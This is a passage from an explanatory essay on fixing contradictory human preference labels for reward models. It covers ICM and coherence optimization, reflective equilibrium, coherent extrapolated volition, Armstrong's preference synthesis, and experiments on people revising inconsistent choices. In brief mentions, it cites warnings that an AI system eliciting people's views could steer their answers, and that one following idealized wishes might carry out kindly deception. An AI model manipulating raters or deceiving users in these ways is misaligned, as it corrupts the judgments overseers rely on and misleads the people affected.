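The last rule lets the search escape from bad labelings early and makes it stricter later. Step 3 is itself a small repair, and it is necessary because the penalty for inconsistency is weak. With α at its usual starting value of 50, one point of inconsistency counts about as much as lowering the probability of one label from 90% to 88%.

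On Alpaca, a dataset of paired answers to users' requests, a model fine-tuned on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four human raters on 68.0% of test pairs. The figure was 65.5% for a model fine-tuned on human labels and 65.2% for one fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels. The human training data had only one label per pair, so ICM's advantage over human labels may come partly from avoiding individual raters' errors.

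In a larger test, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons using a variant of ICM. They trained one reward model on those labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. A separate reward model scored them, so the test did not directly measure whether people would like both equally.

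### What ICM can and cannot repair

ICM's logical rules were very simple. On Alpaca, the only one was that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". On the tests of mathematics and truthfulness, it was that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. The consistency check compares only two labels at a time, so it cannot detect a cycle of three comparisons or the three-way conflict in the running example. If a developer treated the description as settled, the conflict would be only between the example's rule and its comparison, and the check could detect it.

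Wen and colleagues think that mutual predictability probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency that nobody has to write down. But the simple rule was still essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always ended with the same label on every statement, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

Another ICM experiment shows that consistent labels can still be wrong. Five people judged which post in each pair of blog posts a man had written. Their labels never broke the logical rule, so a program that looked only for contradictions would have found nothing to repair. Yet only 60% of their labels were correct on the test pairs, while models given ICM's labels reached about 80%.

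ICM also failed in a test that Wen and colleagues designed to make it fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model learned in pretraining links a poem's quality to mentioning the sun. This is a serious limit for preference learning, where developers pay raters partly to learn preferences that a model could not have predicted. If the rater in the running example has an unusual but considered view of how much clarity is worth, ICM would replace it with a more typical one.

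It is also unclear how much of ICM's success came from the search for coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried simpler methods on the same datasets. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of its performance with correctly labeled examples. Another method made the model's own predictions logically consistent, then fed them back to it as examples. This recovered 83–100% of the improvement that correct example labels gave. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their Alpaca run, its label accuracy climbed to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. They point out that the consistency check for truthfulness relied on the true labels, which could have leaked the answers. The Alpaca check did not rely on the true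 labels, but their results suggest that matching human labels on that dataset is not a demanding test.

### When coherence leads to accuracy

Coherent labels can be false, so the success of such methods needs explaining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model, called the prior, assigns to the whole set. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries. The first combination has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, and the second has a coherence of log₂ 0.175, or −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is therefore more coherent, even though mustard is the more popular burger sauce, at 35%.

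A coherence of −100 means that 100 bits are enough to describe the answers to someone who already has the prior. Qiu and colleagues use this to limit how misleading a good score on known answers can be. Suppose a developer knows the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1−δ, the accuracy on those N questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

√((−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

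With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points for a set of answers with a coherence of −100, and 32 points for one with a coherence of −1,000. A simple pattern that fits the known answers is less likely than a complex one to have fitted them by luck.

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues covers methods that reward agreement with known answers and penalize long descriptions. They prove that the guaranteed minimum accuracy of these methods is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that process. The guarantee concerns very unlucky outcomes, and they stress that a method with the best guarantee can still perform worse than others in ordinary cases.

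The theorem does not show that the most coherent answers are true, and it assumes some known answers. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that coherence alone can achieve the same result when the prior has already learned from correct answers. ICM also optimizes a slightly different quantity, because it predicts each label from all the others, while their coherence measure predicts each answer only from the ones before it.

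Their experiments support a link between coherence and accuracy in mathematics. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard problems and for wrong but convincing ones, and gave both to a much smaller model. The small model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. In another test, 40 rounds of searching for coherent answers raised a small model's accuracy on school math problems from 24.9% to 35.6%.

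### Values without an answer key

Unlike school math, values have no answer key that is independent of opinion, so researchers usually use a record of what people said instead. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries and three US political groups would answer survey questions, then gave the inferred answers to a model as examples. The model predicted each group's most common answer to new questions as well as it did when given real survey answers. Its accuracy was 71.7% with inferred answers and 71.2% with real ones for the countries, and 81.9% and 81.0% for the political groups. The model did about eight points worse with examples that were equally accurate but less coherent.

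So coherence helped the model learn what groups of people think. But the test scored the model against survey answers, which are stated judgments, so a method that corrected a common lapse in those judgments would have lost points. The test therefore cannot show whether coherence makes such judgments better. Mahbub and colleagues connect their approach to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust principles and particular judgments until they fit together, but they did not measure whether anyone accepted the adjusted judgments.

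The theorem runs into the same difficulty. It requires a process that generates correct answers, and for values someone has to say what that process is. If correct means what raters usually say, the ideal prior predicts their habits, including their habitual contradictions. Suppose a model makes these predictions about a rater who has confirmed that X leaves out a risk and Y states it:

| | Prefers Y | Prefers X |
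|---|---|---|
| Accepts the rule about risks | 35% | 40% |
| Rejects the rule | 5% | 20% |

The most coherent combination, at 40%, is to accept the rule and prefer X, which is the contradiction in the running example. Coherence here measures predictability, and a mistake that most people make is predictable. If the developer forbids this combination with a logical constraint, the search will select accepting the rule and preferring Y, at 35%. But the correction then comes from the constraint rather than from coherence, and the 35% depends on the model's guess about which of the two judgments people would rather keep.

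Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers who care about values could use a prior that already has good ones, such as a model trained with RLHF on safety data. That model learned from raters' comparisons, so it may have inherited the lapses that the developer wants to remove. Qiu and colleagues also warn that if the prior differs even slightly from the intended values, strong optimization can produce arbitrarily large alignment failures.

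They are more hopeful about moral progress, and give the example of slavery, which people came to see as immoral because it was inconsistent with principles of innate human rights. The example shows that noticing a contradiction can start a moral change. But a defender of slavery could also have restored consistency by denying that the rights belonged to everyone, and some did. Reformers needed a reason beyond consistency to keep the principle and reject slavery.

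One remedy is to involve people only where the calculation is least certain. Mahbub and colleagues tried this with the countries on which ICM did worst. For Nigeria, they replaced four of ICM's inferred answers with real ones, choosing the questions on which it was least confident, and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 percentage points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. The labels became less coherent as they became more accurate, so the labels the model found most coherent had misrepresented Nigerian opinion.

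This works only if the method has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on a mixture of math solutions and political opinions. They included feeding a model's predictions back to it, which needs less compute than ICM, but did not run ICM. A good method would give extreme scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions, which have no objectively correct label. Every method without access to the right labels was nearly as confident about the opinions as about the math.

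In another test, Canavan and colleagues asked for political statements to be labeled by factual correctness, and nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. A program labeling medical answers could likewise sort them by friendliness when the developer had asked about safety. Its labels would be coherent and confident, so they would not prompt the program to send the running example back to the rater.

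## Predicting what the rater would judge on reflection

Repair drops whichever judgment carries the least weight or fits worst with the rest, but the rater might have dropped a different one. A developer could instead aim for the reflective closure, which is what the rater would judge after thinking the conflict through. Developers can't ask every rater about every conflict, so a model would have to predict most of these judgments. Philosophers have long used similar ideas to explain how people justify moral principles and what is good for a person. Many of the objections to those ideas apply to raters too.

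### How reflective closure differs from logical closure

Logical closure depends only on the judgments, and adding another judgment never removes anything from it. Reflective closure also depends on the rater, the information they have, and how they reflect. It can leave out judgments the rater began with, and learning one more fact can make the rater take back a conclusion. It can also remain inconsistent if the rater sees a conflict but cannot resolve it.

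In the running example, a rater who thinks about the three judgments could end up in any of five positions.

| What the rater does | The rater's view afterward | Better answer | The rule in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the comparison | The missing warning matters more than X's clarity | Y | Applies in full |
| Corrects the description | X does state the risk, in its last line | X | Applies in full |
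| Gives up the rule | A warning is one merit among several | X | No longer applies |
| Narrows the rule | Warnings come first unless the other answer is far easier to understand | X | Applies outside the exception |
| Accepts the conflict | Each judgment still seems right, though one must be wrong | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The rater would rank X above Y whether they corrected the description, gave up the rule or narrowed it, so the label on this pair would be the same. But each change would affect other pairs differently, so the developer needs the rater's reason as well as the final choice. A rater may also reasonably accept the conflict, like the author in Makinson's preface paradox, and then the developer has no label to train on.

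### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Mandle and Reidy (2015) note in *Reflective equilibrium* that Rawls traced the idea to Nelson Goodman's 1955 work on the justification of inductive reasoning. Goodman held that rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept are justified by their fit with each other. We amend a rule if it permits an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

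Rawls applied the method of reflective equilibrium to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other in light of relevant arguments and theories. The method starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A rater hurrying through a paid queue of comparisons may not meet these conditions.

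When a principle and a judgment clash, Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the person decides case by case, according to what seems most likely to be correct after due consideration. Minimal-change repair also gives up the weaker commitment, but the developer fixes the weights in advance. In reflective equilibrium, the person's confidence in each judgment can change during the process.

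In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgments and makes only minor changes. Rawls wanted people to go on to wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979. Wide equilibrium also requires considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. A rater in the running example could reach a narrow equilibrium by adding an exception for very clear answers. To reach a wide one, the rater would also ask why warnings matter and whether patients read them. The rater might then replace the rule with another, such as preferring the answer that leaves patients safer.

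To prevent circular support, Daniels added the requirement that the background theories rest on judgments other than the ones the principle is meant to fit. The same precaution makes sense for preference data. If a developer gets a rule by having an AI model summarize a rater's comparisons, the rule will agree with those comparisons, but this is no further evidence that the comparisons are right.

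Rawls also proposed leaving out judgments that people make with hesitation. Critics replied that this can remove judgments that would correct a person's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a hesitant sympathy for equality and liberty. If that person discards the hesitant judgments at the start, they have fewer judgments left that could correct their commitments. A developer who filters out low-confidence labels before looking for conflicts takes a similar risk, because a rater may have hesitated over X after half noticing the omission.

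Philosophers have often used reflective equilibrium, but *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) found almost no earlier attempts to formalize it, and offered a model of its own. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares the method with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a language model to critique and revise its answers according to written principles. Brophy finds the two similar in structure, but notes that Constitutional AI's principles stay fixed, whereas in wide reflective equilibrium a firm judgment about a case can change a principle. By that standard, if many careful raters narrowed the rule about warnings, the designers should consider rewriting it.

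### Ideal advisers

Reflective equilibrium is a state that an actual person works toward, whereas full-information accounts tie a person's good to what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the motivation for these accounts with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would not benefit her.

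In Peter Railton's version, the informed self is an adviser. As Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. In the running example, a fully informed patient already knows about the side effect and might prefer to read X, which is clearer, but would recommend Y to the actual patient, who doesn't know. A developer who predicts reflective judgments should likewise ask what the informed rater would want ordinary users to read, rather than which answer the rater would enjoy more.

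Shemmer argues that the adviser cannot want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want, so I must have some rational way to acquire the desire. What the adviser can reasonably recommend therefore depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. This limit is also useful for predicted labels. If a predicted judgment rests on pharmacology that the rater could never follow, the rater cannot reach it rationally, and the developer should attribute it to the pharmacologists.

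### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extended the idea from one person's good to the goals of a very powerful AI system. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Extrapolated wishes count only to the extent that they agree across people.

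The wish to be a better person can reveal a hidden contradiction. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If Fred would be horrified at the decision once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition. A rater could face a milder version of this contradiction if they chose X for its friendly tone but believed that tone should never make up for a missing warning.

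Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable, and calls the terms ad hoc:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It is short if the rater would agree as soon as someone pointed out the omission, and longer if the rater would first need a course in drug safety.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. It is large if the rater might go either way.
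- Muddle is self-contradiction. A rater is muddled if they would complain about the missing warning on being given X and about the lack of clarity on being given Y.

Yudkowsky recommends that people helping their friends extrapolate only short distances. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at such predictions and too eager to run other people's lives. When spread and muddle are high, he says, an AI system that extrapolates volition should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

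Yudkowsky also thinks that a distant or uncertain extrapolation should have more power to prevent something than to bring it about. A developer could similarly leave a pair out of the training data based on a fairly uncertain prediction that the rater would regret choosing X, but train on Y over X only if the prediction were much more certain.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that this approach requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They would instead hold AI systems to a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, which developers can check against outside evidence today. A system that followed the volition of idealized people would carry out any kindly deception they approved of, but one held to the minimum standard would not. Kazeev and Phan still leave a wide range of legitimate value tradeoffs to people's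 preferences. Their standard could rule out an answer that misleads patients about a danger, but when both answers are acceptable, it would not determine how much weight to give clarity. The developer would still have to choose between the rater's first judgment and a considered one.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong has proposed building up a person's values from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ only along one dimension, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". Armstrong locates these preferences in people's mental models of the world. This avoids the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for inference from behavior, but it requires an assumption that observation cannot establish.

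The synthesis has roughly four stages:

1. Find the person's partial preferences and how strongly they hold each one. Where a preference has to come from a question, keep the question short and ordinary, because a long conversation can create preferences that were not there before.
2. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations.
3. Use the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to raise or lower the weights. "I want to be more generous" adds weight to generous preferences.
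4. Add up the weighted preferences to get a single measure of value. Some meta-preferences concern this step, such as wanting simple principles to count for more, and they can change the method of combination.

In the running example, suppose clarity favors X with a weight of 3 and the warning favors Y with a weight of 2, so X wins by 1. The rater also has a meta-preference that style should not distract from safety. If it is strong enough to halve the weight of clarity, the totals become 1.5 and 2, and Y wins. If it reduces the weight by only a fifth, clarity still has a weight of 2.4, and X wins. The rater's own view of how to settle the conflict can therefore change the result, but only if it is strong enough.

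Armstrong also considers explaining a contradiction to the person and asking for a verdict. The verdict may depend on the wording, so Armstrong would look at the spread of verdicts across many versions of the explanation. If the person usually gives the same verdict once they have most of the relevant arguments, it is a strong candidate for their considered view. If small changes in the order of the arguments or in thinking time reverse the verdict, the preference is weak.

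This proposal does not always put consistency first. People sometimes keep a view even when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and Armstrong thinks we would not want them to give way every time, especially if their reasoning skills are limited. Suppose a rater hears an argument for never omitting a serious risk, cannot answer it, and still thinks X is better. The rater may be right to suspect a hidden flaw. In Armstrong's scheme, the argument overrides the preference only to the extent that the rater gives weight to being rational in the sense of accepting arguments they can't answer.

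Critics have pointed out that some people have confident but ignorant meta-preferences, and that a synthesis that followed them could do a lot of damage. Armstrong would rely more on ordinary preferences in such cases, but someone would have to recognize those cases. Critics have also pointed out that it is hard to extend preferences to unfamiliar situations. A person who values happy experiences may have no idea which physical systems can have them, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet work this out.

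### Objections to idealization

A rater's reflection might have more than one stable end point. In the running example, narrowing the rule and withdrawing the comparison would each make the judgments consistent, and the same person could settle on either. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon, a defender of the method, recommends going back to the step where two lines of reflection diverged and asking which decision was better. If both decisions still look sound, Scanlon is willing to call both views justified.

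Brophy suggests choosing between equilibria as scientists choose between theories, by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with evidence. This is less convincing for preferences, since a rule about warnings is not closer to what the rater values just because it is simpler. A developer can sometimes avoid choosing. If every equilibrium the rater is likely to reach ranks both X and Y above a third answer, the developer can train on those two comparisons and leave the order of X and Y open.

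The order in which a person considers arguments can also affect the conclusion they reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and framing of cases. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide reflection reply that it includes knowledge of these biases, so people can correct for them. The study gives some reason to doubt that people do so.

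A developer can at least measure how much the order of review affects raters' judgments. Suppose 80% of raters choose Y when they read the rule before looking at the answers again, and 40% choose Y when they look at the answers first. The average of 60% describes neither group, and the raters have no reflective judgment here that is independent of the procedure. If the figures were 80% and 78%, the order would matter little.

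Someone also has to choose the idealizing conditions. The same rater might move toward Y after an hour with a pharmacologist but toward X after an hour with confused patients. More information doesn't always improve the rater's judgment. A rater who has studied the medicine can no longer read X as a new patient would, and so may be a worse judge of its clarity.

One response is to let the person choose the conditions, as Yudkowsky's definition does by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would wish. But if the idealized person is to choose, the developer must already have some way of idealizing them. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers have to supply a starting procedure, and hopes it will be good enough to find a better one. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists circularity among the problems with the view that you should value whatever an idealized version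 of you would value.

The most basic objection is that a hypothetical person's judgments may have no authority over the actual person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. One difficulty with such accounts is that some kinds of knowledge exclude others. An adviser who knew every possible life from the inside could no longer know what it is like to live one of them without knowing the rest. The adviser may also have changed so much that the original person has no reason to defer to them.

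Carlsmith had tended to favor the idealizing view, but came to doubt that it can provide a privileged standard of value. One problem, which Carlsmith calls passivity, is that people cannot forever try to approximate their idealized self, and must sometimes decide who to be. If the rater has never settled how much clarity matters, there may not yet be an answer for a model to predict.

Much of the ordinary idea survives this criticism, because Carlsmith still accepts that people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value. A rater who cares about warnings but forgot that X lacks one has made such a mistake, and predicting the correction requires little idealization. The objections apply far more strongly to predictions about how the rater would trade clarity against safety after a month of study.

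### Training on reflective judgments

A reward model can learn from reflective judgments in the same way as from stated ones, once the developer has some. A practical procedure would run as follows:

1. Select a sample of detected conflicts and record the rater's original judgments.
2. Show the rater the judgments that conflict, varying the order and wording, and give them time to think.
3. Record which of the five positions the rater takes, with the reason.
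4. Train a model to predict the position from the original judgments and the two answers.
5. Use its predictions to label conflicts that no rater has reviewed, and send the uncertain ones to people.

The person or system that presents the conflict to the rater should have no stake in the result. Armstrong warns that a system that both questions people and pursues the goals it learns from them has an incentive to steer their answers. A reward developer could create a similar problem by using the AI system under training to explain the conflicts.

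Suppose the model predicts that a rater has a 54% chance of withdrawing the comparison, 6% of correcting the description, 12% of giving up the rule, 18% of narrowing it and 10% of accepting the conflict. Leaving aside the last case, the probability that the rater would prefer X is 36/90, or 40%. The developer can train on this probability q in place of a definite label by using the penalty

−q ln P − (1−q) ln(1−P)

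where P is the reward model's probability that X is preferred. The penalty is lowest when P equals q, which puts Y about 0.41 points above X.

But that small gap could mean that the rater finds the answers almost equally good, or that the rater will have a firm view the developer can't predict. A single score doesn't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice and ask the rater instead of guessing. The five predictions are also more informative than the label. Suppose two other answers are equally clear, but only one states a risk. The rule still favors the answer with the warning if the rater withdraws the comparison, corrects the description or narrows the rule. These three responses have a total probability of 78%, so the developer can be fairly confident about that pair while remaining unsure about X and Y.

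The developer should test the predictions on new conflicts and new raters. Overall accuracy can mislead. If experiments showed that 70% of raters keep their original comparison, a program that always predicts no change would be right 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to report how well the model identifies the raters who do change.

### An experiment with reflective dialogue

The closest experiment is in Blair, Larson and Law (2025), *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They built a separate reward model for each person from a conversation with GPT-3.5. In their first study, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully while gathering apples near three others, each with its own orchard. In the second, nine participants decided whom an autonomous car should spare in dilemmas adapted from the Moral Machine experiment.

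Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. The language model then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others they might consider, and the person explained why these did or did not matter. People whose view had changed could revisit the examples. The system next asked about the example where its prediction was least certain. Finally, the language model was given the whole conversation and judged new cases. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second.

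After the dialogue, participants labeled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues compared their system with one that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue, testing both on 20 cases per person.

| Study | Participants | With reflective dialogue | Without it | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behavior | 21 | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| Car dilemmas | 9 | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

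The figures for respectful behavior are balanced accuracy, which weights the respectful and disrespectful cases equally. In that study, small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 59%, whereas the dialogue system used only four examples. In the car study, the networks were more accurate than the dialogue system (79% against 65%). Reflective dialogue therefore helped most where people's standards differed widely and labels were scarce. All the participants came from one university, and the gain in the car study is very uncertain because only nine people took part.

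Some participants changed their minds. In interviews after the first study, five described reconsidering their idea of respect when the system suggested other features. Seven of the 21 went back over the examples, compared with one of nine in the car study. But the system improved predictions even for people whose opinions didn't change, which suggests part of the gain came from giving the language model a fuller account of what they already thought.

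In the experiment, the system offered people further features to consider, but it never looked for contradictions in their judgments or asked anyone to resolve one. Participants labeled the test cases only after the dialogue, so the accuracy figures do not measure how their judgments had changed. A test of reflective closure would need each person's labels from before and after they saw a specific contradiction, and a model that predicted the later labels from the earlier ones.

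## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

In experiments with gambles, economists show people a specific contradiction in their own choices and record what each person changes. The dialogue experiment did not include this kind of test for AI outputs. The economists' experiments grew out of a 1952 dispute over whether a particular pair of choices was a mistake.

### Savage's reversal

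At a conference in Paris that year, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of French francs:

- Choice 1: A, 100 for certain, or B, a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Choice 2: C, an 11% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, or D, a 10% chance of 500 and otherwise nothing.

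Savage picked A and D, as many people do. This combination contradicts expected utility theory, which Savage was then developing. In that theory, a person attaches a value u to each outcome and prefers the option with the higher average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Choosing A over B then means

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). The same steps show that choosing D over C means 0.11 u(100) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0), so no values of u can satisfy both inequalities.

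The conflict is easier to see if the prize depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so they give no reason to prefer either. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. This reasoning relies on independence, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse a person's preference between them. Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, is closely related.

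After thinking the problem through in this way, Savage kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote of the switch in his 1954 book, "I have corrected an error". Allais instead kept the choices of A and D, which he thought very prudent people would make, and gave up the rule. According to Mongin, economists later treated the problem mainly as evidence that people break the theory, but Allais had meant it as an argument about how a rational person should choose.

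### Gilboa's test

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a way to settle such disputes, which Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. A choice is irrational for a person if they would change it after seeing the rule and what their choices imply, and rational if they would stand by it. By this test, picking A and D was irrational for Savage but rational for Allais.

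The test counts only changes that come from realizing an implication, not from learning a new fact, so it fits hidden contradictions well.

People's responses to being shown an inconsistency can also be misleading. A person may stand by a choice because they did not understand the explanation, or change it because an expert seemed to want them to.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) concluded that Savage's reasoning withstands a philosophical objection to the idea that people can reason their way to rationality. But they deny that it supports behavioral scientists who claim to identify and counteract other people's errors. Of the four responses to a hidden contradiction, Savage's example supports exposure but not repair.

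### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this idea into an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first asked participants which rules they wanted to follow. Six of the rules were standard axioms of choice:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick P from P, Q and R, you also pick P when only P and Q are available.
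- Transitivity: if you pick P over Q and Q over R, you pick P over R.
- Consistency: if you pick P over Q once, you always do.
- Dominance: you pick P over Q if, for any amount of money, P gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount.
- Independence: the rule in Allais's problem.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both does not change which one you pick.

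The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you pick P over Q and Q over R, you pick R over P", and six meaningless rules as filler. They drew the rules with colored circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants either endorsed it, which meant letting it make a choice for them, or made the choice themselves. Their payment could depend on this decision.

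Participants then faced 33 lottery problems, most of which the researchers had picked because people in earlier experiments had broken the axioms on them. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the choices they had made, and briefly explained which choices would have followed the rule. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

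On average, 85% of participants wanted to follow each axiom, and about 10% wanted to follow its opposite. But people who wanted to follow an axiom did not follow it any better than people who didn't. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The table gives the results of the review. The rows do not add up to 100% because a few people either dropped the rule and changed their choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.

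| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

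Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The overall figure depends heavily on dominance, which accounts for 41% of the conflicts. The researchers included several problems that tempt people to break it. If each axiom counted equally, the figures would be about 57% of conflicts for changing choices and about 7% for dropping the rule.

More than a third of the conflicts remained. Tiredness explains some of this. In a version where people had to pay $1 to keep control of a choice, they endorsed more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to resolve one involving a given rule, and 65% at their last. In the main version the figures were 31% and 40%, a difference that could be due to chance.

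Some participants may also have thought that the rule was good in general but wrong in this case. They reviewed each conflict separately and couldn't add exceptions, so the obvious response was to keep both the rule and the choice. In the running example, a rater who narrows the rule about warnings would look the same as one who didn't bother to answer.

### How much of the revision is obedience

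People might change a choice simply because it conflicts with an official-looking rule. The opposite rules help measure this, since nobody has a good reason to follow them. Among participants who resolved a conflict entirely in favor of either the rule or their own choices, 79% sided with the rule when it was an axiom, and 36% did when it was an opposite rule. The gap suggests that most participants paid attention to what the rules meant, but 36% is high for rules designed to be unappealing.

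In an online follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence alone on 500 people, and the gap disappeared. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, the same rate at which they changed them to fit its opposite. A researcher who had tested only independence, and not its opposite, would have counted nearly a third of the violations as corrected mistakes.

The follow-up included a cognitive reflection test, which asks questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. Those who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, while those who dropped the rule took 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the fast responders may have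 felt more strongly about the rule, or may have relied on it when they found the choice hard. One participant wrote that the conflicting choices were "the ones that troubled me most". The figures are equally consistent with people accepting the rule's answer without much thought.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data. They compared each axiom with its opposite, gave equal weight to each person who had broken a given rule, and allowed for the tendency of one person's answers to be similar. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

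They then tested the irrelevant alternatives axiom on 451 people online. The axiom again did better than its opposite, but both effects were much smaller than in the laboratory.

| Irrelevant alternatives | Laboratory | Online replication |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the axiom | 83% | 78% |
| Wanted its opposite | 12% | 51% |
| Average share of violations corrected, axiom | 71% | 21% |
| Average share of violations corrected, opposite | 17% | 7% |

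At least 29% of the online participants must have asked for both the axiom and its opposite, even though the two always give contradictory answers. Many of them probably did not understand the rules or did not read them closely. This matters for preference data because raters often do similar work online.

The missing effect for the other four axioms is harder to interpret. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, the highest rate of all. But few people had wanted its opposite, which left only seven violations to compare, so the comparison could hardly have reached significance. For dominance, independence and branch independence, Bayle and colleagues point out that people have to reason about mixtures of lotteries to apply the rules, and may not see that they have broken one even when told. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who keep breaking independence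 reject it as a standard. Revision data alone cannot separate these explanations, because people may leave their choices unchanged whether they reject a rule or don't understand how they broke it.

### Mistakes and intentional violations

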